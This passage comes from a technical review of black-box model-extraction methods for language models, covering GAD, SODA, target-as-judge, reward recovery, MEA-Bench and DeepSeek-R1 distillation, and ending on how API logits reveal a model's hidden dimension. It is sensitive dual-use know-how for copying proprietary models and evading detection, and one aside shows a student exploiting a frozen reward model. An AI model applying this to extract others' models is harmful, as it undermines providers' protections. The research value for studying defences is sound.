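| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| Target | 51.7 | | | 49.8 | | |

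GAD beat SeqKD for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on LMSYS-Chat and by 1.1 to 1.9 on the other sets, where SeqKD added little and made the largest student slightly worse. If GPT-4o gives its own answer 8.5 out of 10, the 7B student's rise from 49.2 to 50.8 corresponds to a grade of about 8.8 instead of 8.2. In almost every comparison using three of the students, human judges preferred GAD's reply more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

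These scores are a poor measure of how much ability the student gained, however. The 14B student scored 50.0 on Vicuna before any distillation and the target, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.9, so the test can't show how much the student learned from the target. The grader is also told to consider the level of detail, which may favour long replies. On LMSYS-Chat, GAD's replies were 13% to 33% longer than the target's, while those of SeqKD students were within about 3% of the target's length. Gudibande and colleagues found that human raters could mistake style for ability, and a model used as a grader may do the same.

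The choice of checkpoint may have raised the scores too. Chi and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 steps and, among the copies whose replies had an acceptable length, reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score. If they made that choice using the same test prompts, the best of several dozen noisy scores would be somewhat too high, for SeqKD as well as GAD.

Some of the evidence favours SeqKD for a copier who wants fidelity, because its replies shared more word sequences with the target's than GAD's did. Chi and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to local patterns, because SeqKD's GPT-4o score was lower, but sharing the target's wording is part of fidelity.

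### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

The most informative experiment in the GAD paper compares a discriminator that keeps training with one that is fixed. For the fixed discriminator, Chi and colleagues trained the student by SeqKD, trained a discriminator on that student's replies, and then froze it and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps the student had learned to exploit it, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike the target's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

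This difference makes sense. If long replies score well, the student's replies become long while the target's do not. A discriminator that is still being trained on both will learn to treat excessive length as a sign of the student, and the reward for it disappears.

The student and discriminator also have to remain evenly matched. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0 on LMSYS-Chat, no better than SeqKD's 49.2. Pairing the 3B student with a 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, probably because the student learns little when the discriminator can always tell its answers from the teacher's.

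GAD may also depend on a large query budget. With only 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues obtained a student that produced very repetitive text. Another paper on the method, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, appeared in September 2026.

### Using the student's old answers as bad examples

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, remove the discriminator. They assume that a small student's reply is almost always worse than a frontier model's, so no judge is needed. SODA has three stages:

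1. The untrained student writes one reply to each prompt.
2. The student trains by cross-entropy on the target's replies, as a warm-up.
3. The student trains by direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the target's reply as the preferred answer and its own original reply as the rejected one.

Write $P_w$ for the student after the warm-up and $y_0$ for the original reply. The loss for each prompt is

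$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_S(y_T|x)}{P_w(y_T|x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_S(y_0|x)}{P_w(y_0|x)}\right)$$

At the start of the third stage, $P_S$ equals $P_w$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training raises the log-probability of the target's reply by 10 and lowers that of the original reply by 10, the expression in brackets becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. The size of the gradient with respect to each reply's log-probability falls from 0.05 to 0.012, so pairs that the student already separates well have less influence on training.

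Chen and colleagues call the method semi on-policy because the student never writes new answers during training. The rejected replies show what this student tends to get wrong, but they don't change as it learns.

### What the preference loss aims for

SODA's loss also has an ideal solution. By the same argument about odds as for the discriminator, a student that minimised it with unlimited data would satisfy

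$$P_S(y|x)\;\propto\;P_w(y|x)\left(\frac{P_T(y|x)}{P_0(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the untrained student. With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Suppose the target gives a short answer 70% of the time and a long one 30%, and the student is evenly split both before and after the warm-up. At β = 1, the solution would be the target's own 70%. At β = 0.1, the student would give the short answer 99.98% of the time.

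Chen and colleagues describe SODA's result as close to the target's distribution, but the loss at this setting has a different optimum. Training for a single pass through the data probably stops well short of that optimum. Longer training could make the student exaggerate whatever distinguishes the target from the original student, which might do little harm to capability but would reduce fidelity.

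The loss also cannot treat two answers as equally good. If the target writes "It arrives at 11:05" and the student had written "It gets in at 11:05", DPO still lowers the probability of the student's correct answer. A discriminator could give both replies the same score. Chen and colleagues accept that the assumption behind SODA weakens for large students and may fail at 72 billion parameters. On easy questions, it could fail at much smaller sizes.

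### SODA's results

Chen and colleagues used the GAD paper's prompts and GPT-5-Chat replies with four of its students. SODA scored at least as high as GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Training the Qwen2.5 7B student on eight Nvidia H100 processors took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD, and used 36.6 gigabytes of memory per processor with SODA and 50.4 with GAD.

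The saving in computing resources is much better established than the gain in quality. Chen and colleagues took the scores for GAD, SeqKD and the untrained students from the GAD paper rather than rerunning the models. Their students chose the most probable token at each step, whereas Chi and colleagues sampled replies with some randomness. That difference alone could account for a lead of 0.9 points. The comparison also omits SODA's student after the warm-up, so it doesn't show how much the preference stage contributed.

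Their other experiments avoid these problems by changing one part of SODA at a time:

| LMSYS score | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected replies from the untrained student (SODA) | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Rejected replies from a different student model | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately bad replies from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| New student replies after 100 steps | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| New student replies after 200 steps | 47.8 | 47.4 |

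The first three rows support the claim that a student learns most from its own mistakes. The last two are harder to reconcile with the usual argument for on-policy training, because replacing old replies with current ones made the student worse. Chen and colleagues explain that the newer replies were closer in quality to the target's and so gave a weaker contrast. If so, DPO was penalising many replies that were already good. Fresh replies seem to help only when there is a way to judge their quality.

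Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between SODA and cross-entropy at 1,000 queries, so the gains that Chen and colleagues report may appear only with far more data, a different student or a different test.

### Asking the target to judge

The most direct source of a reward is the target itself. The copier sends it two of the student's answers and asks which is better. With text-only access, the copier otherwise has no evaluation of the student's answers.

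Liang and colleagues tested this idea against LoRD on translation into English. They asked the target to return only the letter of the better version, A or B, and trained the student on its choices with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference copy of the model. They tried several sampling temperatures for the student, where a higher temperature makes its answers more varied:

| Method | Queries | Temperature | BLEU-4 (out of 100) | Rouge-L |
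|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRD | 16 | 0.8 | 27.1 | 56.1 |
| Target as judge | 16 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 44.0 |
| Target as judge | 16 | 1.0 | 22.8 | 48.4 |
| Target as judge | 16 | 1.3 | 21.2 | 47.1 |
| Target as judge | 256 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 21.1 |
| Target as judge | 256 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the student lacked correct answers to learn from. When both of the student's translations are poor, the target still has to choose one, and the student learns to imitate a poor translation.

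The target's choices were also biased towards the second translation. It gave a usable answer in 255 of 256 comparisons, but chose the first translation in only 84 (33%). The order was random, so an unbiased judge would choose the first about half the time, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large. If the target sometimes picked the second translation regardless of quality and otherwise judged fairly, it did so in about a third of the comparisons. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers would reduce the bias but double the number of queries.

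LoRD's loss includes the target's own translation and the SimPO loss doesn't, so the experiment doesn't show that the target's judgements are less useful than LoRD's ranking. LoRD itself failed to converge without its regularisation term, which contains that translation. The student trained on the target's judgements did learn with 16 queries, reaching a BLEU-4 of 20 to 23, compared with 13.0 for the untrained student in the main German experiment, which is probably the same task. A fairer test would keep LoRD's loss and let the target choose the preferred answer.

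Even so, the judgements carry too little information to explain the improvement at 16 queries. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so if the target judged each prompt once, the copier received at most 16 bits, far too little to teach translation. The student probably learned to leave out text around the translation, as it seems to have done in the main experiments. The collapse at 256 queries suggests unstable training, since more judgements should have given the student more information. Liang and colleagues kept the settings they had used for LoRD, which may not suit SimPO.

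### When a model's judgements do work

Training on a model's judgements has succeeded elsewhere, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model replaces the people who compare answers. Anthropic used RLAIF in its 2022 Constitutional AI method, training a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model can average out some errors in individual judgements and score any number of new answers without further queries. The usual KL penalty also keeps the trained model near its starting point. Liang and colleagues' test had none of these features, so its failure is weak evidence against training on a model's judgements in general.

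*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* describes on-policy verbal distillation (OVD), a method closer to model extraction in which the target repeatedly scores the student's replies. The paper calls OVD effective but notes that keeping the target involved throughout training takes substantial resources.

Asking the target to grade every pair of the student's answers quickly adds up to many queries, because the answers keep changing. LoRD's main settings, with 64 prompts and 512 periods, produce 32,768 pairs. LoRD sends the target only 64 queries, while a copier who asked about every pair would send 32,768. Liang and colleagues add that such requests reveal the copying, since an ordinary customer has little reason to send thousands of pairs of similar answers for grading.

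A rubric could reduce this cost. The target would write a list of criteria once for each prompt, such as "gives the arrival time as 11:05" and "shows the addition", and a cheaper model would check each new answer against the list. The criteria can include the correct result, so a rubric would also avoid rewarding the better of two wrong answers. Researchers have started to use rubrics in on-policy distillation, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* cites a paper on this. The saving would depend on whether the cheaper model could apply the criteria correctly.

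### Recovering the reward behind RLHF

A copier might instead try to reconstruct the reward that shaped the target. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The formula for RLHF's optimum shows why it is possible in principle:

$$\log\frac{P^*(y)}{P_{init}(y)} = \frac{R(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

Comparing a model's probabilities before and after RLHF reveals the reward, except for its scale and a constant for each prompt. In the earlier example with three answers, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.5, the left-hand side is −2.61, −0.61 and 1.39. These values are 2 apart, and multiplying by β gives the original spacing of 1. Without knowing β, one could still recover the order and relative spacing of the rewards.

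*IR³* (2026) does this without needing the probabilities. For each prompt it takes one reply from the model after RLHF, $y_E$, and K replies from the model before it, and trains a reward network to pick out the first:

$$-\log\frac{e^{R(x,y_E)}}{e^{R(x,y_E)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{R(x,y_k)}}$$

With K = 1, this is exactly the loss of GAD's discriminator. GAD compares the target with the student, so its score reflects every difference between them, including knowledge, style and the effects of RLHF. Because *IR³* compares two versions of the same model, its reward reflects only what RLHF changed.

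A copier usually can't make this comparison, because commercial APIs rarely offer the model as it was before RLHF. A copier who used their own student as the earlier version would be doing something like GAD. Inverse reinforcement learning can also work from the target's replies alone. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) recasts one such method as an extension of maximum-likelihood training. The method extracts a reward from the replies and optimises whole sequences, but it doesn't separate the developer's reward from the rest of the target's behaviour.

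### A test on small models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested reward recovery on models whose reward was known. They used RLHF to train language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text. They then trained a new reward model to score non-toxic text above toxic text. Its loss was −x for correctly ranked pairs and −2x for the others, where x is the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's score.

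The recovered reward models separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues then repeated RLHF with the recovered rewards in place of the original. On a set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, they measured how often each model produced one:

| | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
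| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the original. The larger model is a poor test of the recovered reward because the original reward had hardly changed that model's behaviour.

The experiments give only limited evidence that the method recovers the reward. The method is meant to compare replies from the model before and after RLHF, but the main experiments seem to have drawn the training pairs from 1,500 comments already labelled toxic or non-toxic. If so, the accuracy figures mostly show that a small classifier can learn to detect toxicity from labelled examples. Joselowitz and colleagues also knew which behaviour the reward concerned, whereas a commercial model's reward covers many qualities, and someone copying the model would have to guess which prompts reveal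 them.

The reward isn't unique either. Over 60 rounds of training, Joselowitz and colleagues obtained 60 different reward models. Eight of them scored similarly well on the classification test, but some gave large penalties to toxic text while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. They see this as an advantage, because a developer can choose the version that suits a task. It is a problem for a copier, because rewards that agree on the available examples can disagree on text the student has yet to write, and reinforcement learning moves the student towards such text. GAD's frozen discriminator failed after 300 steps in this situation.

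A recovered reward also can rank answers but can't produce them. A student that can't translate Finnish won't learn to from a reward that scores Finnish translations perfectly, because none of its attempts will be good enough to reinforce. Reward recovery could therefore help a copier teach a target's preferences to a student that already has most of the target's skills, but it is a poor way to transfer the skills.

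## Cross-entropy and reinforcement-style methods under the same conditions

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against cross-entropy, each with a different target, set of prompts and test. In MEA-Bench, Liu and colleagues gave six extraction methods the same target, student and budget of 1,000 queries. Cross-entropy did as well as any method on average accuracy, and LoRD and GAD did worse. But Liu and colleagues ran LoRD and GAD with far less training than their inventors used, and cross-entropy probably hardly changed the student.

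### The six-method comparison

The target, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, generated one reply to each prompt by greedy decoding, with a limit of 1,536 tokens. SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD all trained on the same stored replies. The other two methods build their own queries. Model Leeching puts prompts from the common pool into templates and trains only on the answer parsed from each reply. QEDKS expands three seed questions into 498 templated queries and 499 follow-up questions, and trains on the complete replies. Both use ordinary cross-entropy, like SeqKD.

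Every student began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters, known as a LoRA adapter, instead of adjusting all 8 billion, and they didn't tune the adapter's settings for each method. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six public tests, fidelity (BERTScore similarity to the target's replies) and repetition, the share of four-word sequences in a reply that have already appeared in it:

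| | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Average | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 51.9 | 72.2 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 67.3 | 84.8 | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| SODA | 52.0 | 72.1 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 66.9 | 85.1 | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Model Leeching | 56.0 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 77.5 | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 50.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
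| LoRD | 49.2 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.4 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 48.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 | 68.3 | 86.1 | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |

SeqKD outscored LoRD by 3.7 points and GAD by 5.3 points. MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, accounts for more than half of LoRD's shortfall and about three quarters of GAD's. GAD's student also produced very repetitive text.

On five of the six tests, the student writes nothing, and Liu and colleagues take the listed option it gives the highest probability as its answer. These tests therefore can't detect the compounding errors that training on the student's own text is meant to prevent. Only GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, requires a written solution. GAD scored highest there, and the four methods that shared the stored replies were within 1.3 points of SeqKD. With 1,319 questions, each score has a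 standard error of about one point, so GSM8K doesn't separate these methods either.

The averages are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, but a second SeqKD baseline, from a different experiment with the same models and budget, scored 58.29 for accuracy and 0.374 for fidelity. That accuracy is 2.8 points below the first SeqKD score and less than one point above LoRD's. If two runs of the same method can differ this much, LoRD's deficit could be partly noise. GAD's problems are harder to attribute to noise, because its repetition was more than four times SeqKD's.

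### How far the student moved

Liu and colleagues don't report the target's score or the student's score before training. The nearest substitute for the student's initial score is its score after SeqKD with 100 queries, which was 60.70 for accuracy and 0.343 for fidelity. SeqKD makes one pass through the data and adjusts the student once for every 32 replies, so on a single processor it made about three small adjustments, and the student was probably still close to the untrained one.

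With 1,000 queries, SeqKD adjusted the student about 31 times. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points and fidelity fell by 0.006, both small changes compared with the difference between the two SeqKD runs. The comparison therefore suggests that SeqKD left the student almost unchanged while LoRD and GAD made it worse. It probably doesn't show that cross-entropy transferred more of the target's ability than LoRD did.

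This also explains why SODA and SeqKD are so close. In MEA-Bench, SODA starts from the SeqKD student and trains for one more pass at a quarter of SeqKD's learning rate, so each update is smaller. Liu and colleagues drew SODA's rejected replies from the SeqKD student, whereas Chen and colleagues used the untrained one, but this makes little difference when the two students are nearly identical.

For four of the methods, Liu and colleagues also varied the query budget:

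| | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.3 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

With a hundred times as many queries, no method clearly gained accuracy, and SeqKD and SODA lost more than half their fidelity. Repetition rose from 0.12 to 0.46 for SeqKD and to 0.41 for SODA. Model Leeching's fidelity fell to about zero, the level expected of unrelated texts, which makes sense because its student sees only short parsed answers.

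SeqKD's loss of fidelity is harder to explain, because training on more of the target's replies should make the student more like the target. QEDKS uses the same loss on complete replies, with ten times the learning rate and twice as many passes, and it kept its fidelity at 10,000 queries. Chi and colleagues trained SeqKD students on about 200,000 replies, and the students' replies stayed close to the target's in length. Cross-entropy itself is therefore probably not the cause. Something in the pool of prompts or in this implementation seems more likely, but the experiments don't identify it.

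In their tests of defences, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, as the student. With 1,000 queries and no defence, QEDKS scored 63.3, against 57.6 for SeqKD and 57.7 for SODA, whereas on the Llama models it had been two points behind SeqKD. SeqKD's fidelity on the Qwen pair was −0.019, so about 31 small adjustments weren't enough to make the student reply like its target. QEDKS made about four times as many adjustments, and larger ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test LoRD or GAD on this pair.

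### What the benchmark says about LoRD and GAD

MEA-Bench ran LoRD for one period and 1,000 training steps, while Liang and colleagues ran it for 512 periods on 64 prompts, or 32,768 steps. LoRD's ranking relies on how the student has changed since the previous period, and the student changes very little in a single short period.

Two other settings may have affected LoRD. Liu and colleagues set the threshold for the change in an answer's log-probability at 0.1 instead of Liang and colleagues' −0.1, so the target's reply replaces the student's preferred answer more often. They also clipped the regularisation term at 0.2, a value Liang and colleagues don't give. In the earlier worked example, the ratio between the target's reply and the rejected answer was 1.5, which is within the assumed range of −2 to 2 but would exceed a limit of 0.2, so the regularisation term would stop pushing the student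 towards the target's reply. If the implementation averages log-probabilities over the tokens, however, the ratio would be 0.03 and the clip wouldn't apply.

GAD used 1,000 prompts in MEA-Bench, compared with about 200,000 in the experiments that introduced it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* describes training the discriminator as a second estimation problem, because the discriminator must learn what the student's answers look like from a limited sample. With so few prompts in MEA-Bench, the discriminator may have learned superficial differences, which the student then exploited by writing repetitive text.

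MEA-Bench is still evidence against a general claim that reinforcement-style methods beat cross-entropy when queries are scarce. A copier who wants broad ability and runs LoRD or GAD with light training shouldn't expect to do better than with cross-entropy. But Liang and colleagues based their claim on narrow tasks, and MEA-Bench doesn't repeat those experiments. It also can't test their explanation, that cross-entropy is poorly suited to targets trained by reinforcement learning, because it doesn't compare a target before and after that training.

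### Copying DeepSeek-R1 with cross-entropy alone

Reasoning models are a harder test, because reinforcement learning produced much of the ability a copier would want. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) it describes copying R1 into smaller open models. Its students learned by supervised training on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The table gives accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024 (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH-500 (competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming):

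| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
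| DeepSeek-R1, the target | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored within about 9 points of R1 on every test, although R1 has 671 billion parameters. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) identifies the 8-billion-parameter student as a Llama 3.1 model, which puts it in the same family as the student in MEA-Bench.

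These results contradict the strong claim that cross-entropy training doesn't work on a target trained by reinforcement learning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect them. It analyses a simplified reasoning task in which a model must learn to backtrack from wrong turns. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches the model to do this efficiently, while ordinary supervised training can leave it with a search time that grows exponentially. Cross-entropy training on the reinforcement-trained model's reasoning traces avoids that growth, because the traces contain the backtracking.

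DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The model distilled from R1 did better on all four tests, by 25.6 points on AIME and 2.7 on MATH-500. However, the model trained only by reinforcement learning had no target to copy. It had to discover good solutions by itself, while the distilled model learned from solutions found by a much larger one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that cross-entropy is a better way to copy a target than a reinforcement-style method.

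This discovery stage can be especially difficult for small models. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their replies grew longer, the models repeated themselves and made poor use of the extra reasoning. But the starting model matters. Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version.

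### A matched test on competition mathematics

A more recent comparison favours training on the student's own answers. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Their own method, rubric-based on-policy distillation (ROPD), is a version of the rubric approach described earlier. For each problem, the target compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and writes 4 to 12 criteria. It then checks each student answer against each criterion, with the answer's source hidden. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

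The table averages accuracy over two AIME competitions and two rounds of HMMT, another mathematics competition. Hong and colleagues used two targets, so only rows under the same target are directly comparable:

| | What the copier needs from the target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | | 15.6 |
| **Target: Qwen3-30B-A3B** | | 56.5 |
| Cross-entropy on the target's answers | Text | 17.3 |
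| On-policy distillation | Token probabilities | 32.8 |
| ROPD | Text | 45.9 |
| **Target: GPT-5.2** | | |
| GAD | Text | 19.5 |
| Target scores the student's answers | Text | 46.7 |
| ROPD | Text | 49.3 |

Cross-entropy gained only 1.7 points, and GAD gained about 4. Asking GPT-5.2 to score the student's answers gained 31, whereas Liang and colleagues saw a collapse when they used the target as a judge. Hong and colleagues trained with GRPO on thousands of problems whose answers are right or wrong, while Liang and colleagues used at most 256 queries on translation.

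Hong and colleagues matched the training problems but not the query budgets. Checking eight student answers against 4 to 12 criteria takes 32 to 96 verdicts per problem, in addition to the target's four answers and the rubric, whereas cross-entropy learned from a fixed set of answers. The result therefore shows the value of repeated feedback from the target, but it doesn't show which method a copier with a fixed budget should choose. Hong and colleagues also report that ROPD matched on-policy distillation's best AIME 2024 score after 1,600 training samples, while on-policy distillation needed 15,400 to reach it, which suggests that a copier wouldn't need all 17,000 problems.

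The student may also have gained so much because rewards for correct answers brought back reasoning that it had already learned in its original training. The starting scores are for Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without reasoning at length first. A student that had not already learned to reason this way would probably gain less.

### Reinforcement learning after copying

On tasks with checkable answers, a copier can combine cross-entropy distillation with reinforcement learning. The student first learns from the target's replies and then practises on its own, with an automatic check as the reward and no further queries to the target. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared distillation, reinforcement learning and the combination, using the same mathematics questions for each. Reinforcement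 learning alone beat distillation alone for nearly every model. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, but the researchers tested the combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Their finding that reinforcement learning alone beats distillation is the opposite of DeepSeek's. This could be because their main target, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was much weaker than R1. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the share of problems a student solved at least once in many attempts. It seems to widen the range of problems a student can solve, while reinforcement learning makes the student solve them more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing a 7-billion-parameter copy of R1 with models trained by reinforcement learning, which stayed within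 the limits of their starting model.

Other experiments support the two-stage approach:

- *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) taught a 4-billion student to reason by writing programs. After supervised training it scored 48.1%, below both its 27-billion teacher (64.7%) and its own starting model when prompted to use the same tools (62.9%). Reinforcement learning then added 29.9 points and took it past the teacher.
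- *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) continued training distilled students of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters after supervised training had stopped helping. Reinforcement learning improved their benchmark scores, and especially their ability to recover when reasoning had gone wrong. The paper's proposed explanation is that supervised training shows the student only successful solutions.
- *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that reinforcement learning without a supervised warm-up severely damaged two 7-billion students.

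The first of these results matters for evaluation, because a student that looks like a failed copy straight after supervised training can still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. A higher score at that stage doesn't guarantee a better final model either. A student whose predictions are too concentrated on one way of answering explores less during reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) altered the supervised stage to keep the student's predictions more varied, which raised the score after reinforcement learning from 53.7% to 58.7%.

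The evidence for combining the stages is mixed, however. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026), a survey, cites work in which supervised training helped later reinforcement learning mainly when the starting model was weak, and could harm a strong one. It also describes a case where more elaborate combinations seemed to beat supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but only because of bugs in the training software. Once these were fixed, the simpler sequence did best.

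### Why the results differ

The amount of training explains part of the contrast between MEA-Bench and DeepSeek. MEA-Bench made about 31 updates to a small adapter, while DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples. But the number of samples can't be the whole explanation. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews research in which small, high-quality sets of reasoning traces were often enough. s1K, one of the best-known sets, has about 1,000 examples, the same as MEA-Bench's main budget.

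The content of each sample also matters, because a reasoning trace gives the student much more to learn from than a final answer does. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a collection of 2024 mathematics competitions, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in total. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), developers usually truncate such traces at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, about 10 or 20 times the limit in MEA-Bench. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that cross-entropy's error can grow with the length of the reply, but in these experiments the extra information seems to have helped far more than any added error hurt. A copier gets this benefit only if the target's API reveals the reasoning.

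How much reinforcement learning can add depends on whether answers can be checked. In mathematics and programming they can, which gives a reward that doesn't depend on the target model. DeepSeek found supervised training crucial for open-ended questions and creative writing, where reliable rewards are hard to define. On such tasks a copier needs a judge, a discriminator or LoRD's indirect ranking. Most of the weak results for reinforcement-style methods come from these tasks.

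The student's starting point matters too. MEA-Bench's Llama student already followed instructions and came from the same family as its target, and it had little to gain on general tests from a thousand chat replies. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models*, where the training and the tests both concerned reasoning, supervised training raised the same 8-billion-parameter model's average over six scores from 18.0% to 32.5%.

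Finally, the studies of reasoning students measure capability, not fidelity to the target. Matching the target can conflict with solving problems. On a fixed set of student answers to AIME problems, Hong and colleagues found that the target gave a correct answer a higher likelihood than a wrong one only about 35% of the time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't reward the student for resembling the target. The student that reasons in code scored 13 points above its target, so it must often have answered differently. That suits a copier who wants a capable model, but there is much less evidence on how to make a faithful copy. In MEA-Bench, only QEDKS kept its fidelity as the query budget grew.

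## What the API returns: probabilities, reasoning and altered answers

The training methods compared so far need different outputs from the target. MiniLLM needs the target's token probabilities, DeepSeek's small students learned from the target's full reasoning, and SeqKD and LoRD need only the text of its replies. The provider decides which of these its API returns, so it can rule out some methods. It can also change the text so that a student learns less from it while customers still get useful answers. Researchers call this anti-distillation.

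### How probabilities give away part of the model

Before a language model chooses each token, it reduces everything it has read to a list of d numbers, the hidden state. Its last layer turns this list into a score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, by multiplying the hidden state **h** by a matrix W with V rows and d columns:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$$

The hidden dimension d is usually far smaller than V. Every list of logits is a combination of the d columns of W, whatever the prompt, so the logits can vary in only d independent ways. Take an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two:

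$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Prompt C | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 |

For every token, the logit for prompt C is twice the logit for A minus the logit for B. Someone who sees only the logits can discover this. However many prompts they add, they will find only two independent rows of logits, so they can infer that the hidden dimension is two.

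An attacker can also recover W from the logits, but not uniquely. Halving the second column of W and doubling the second number in every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged, just as rescaling the numbers around a neuron does. Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's score for a given prompt, which adds at most one independent direction to the outputs.

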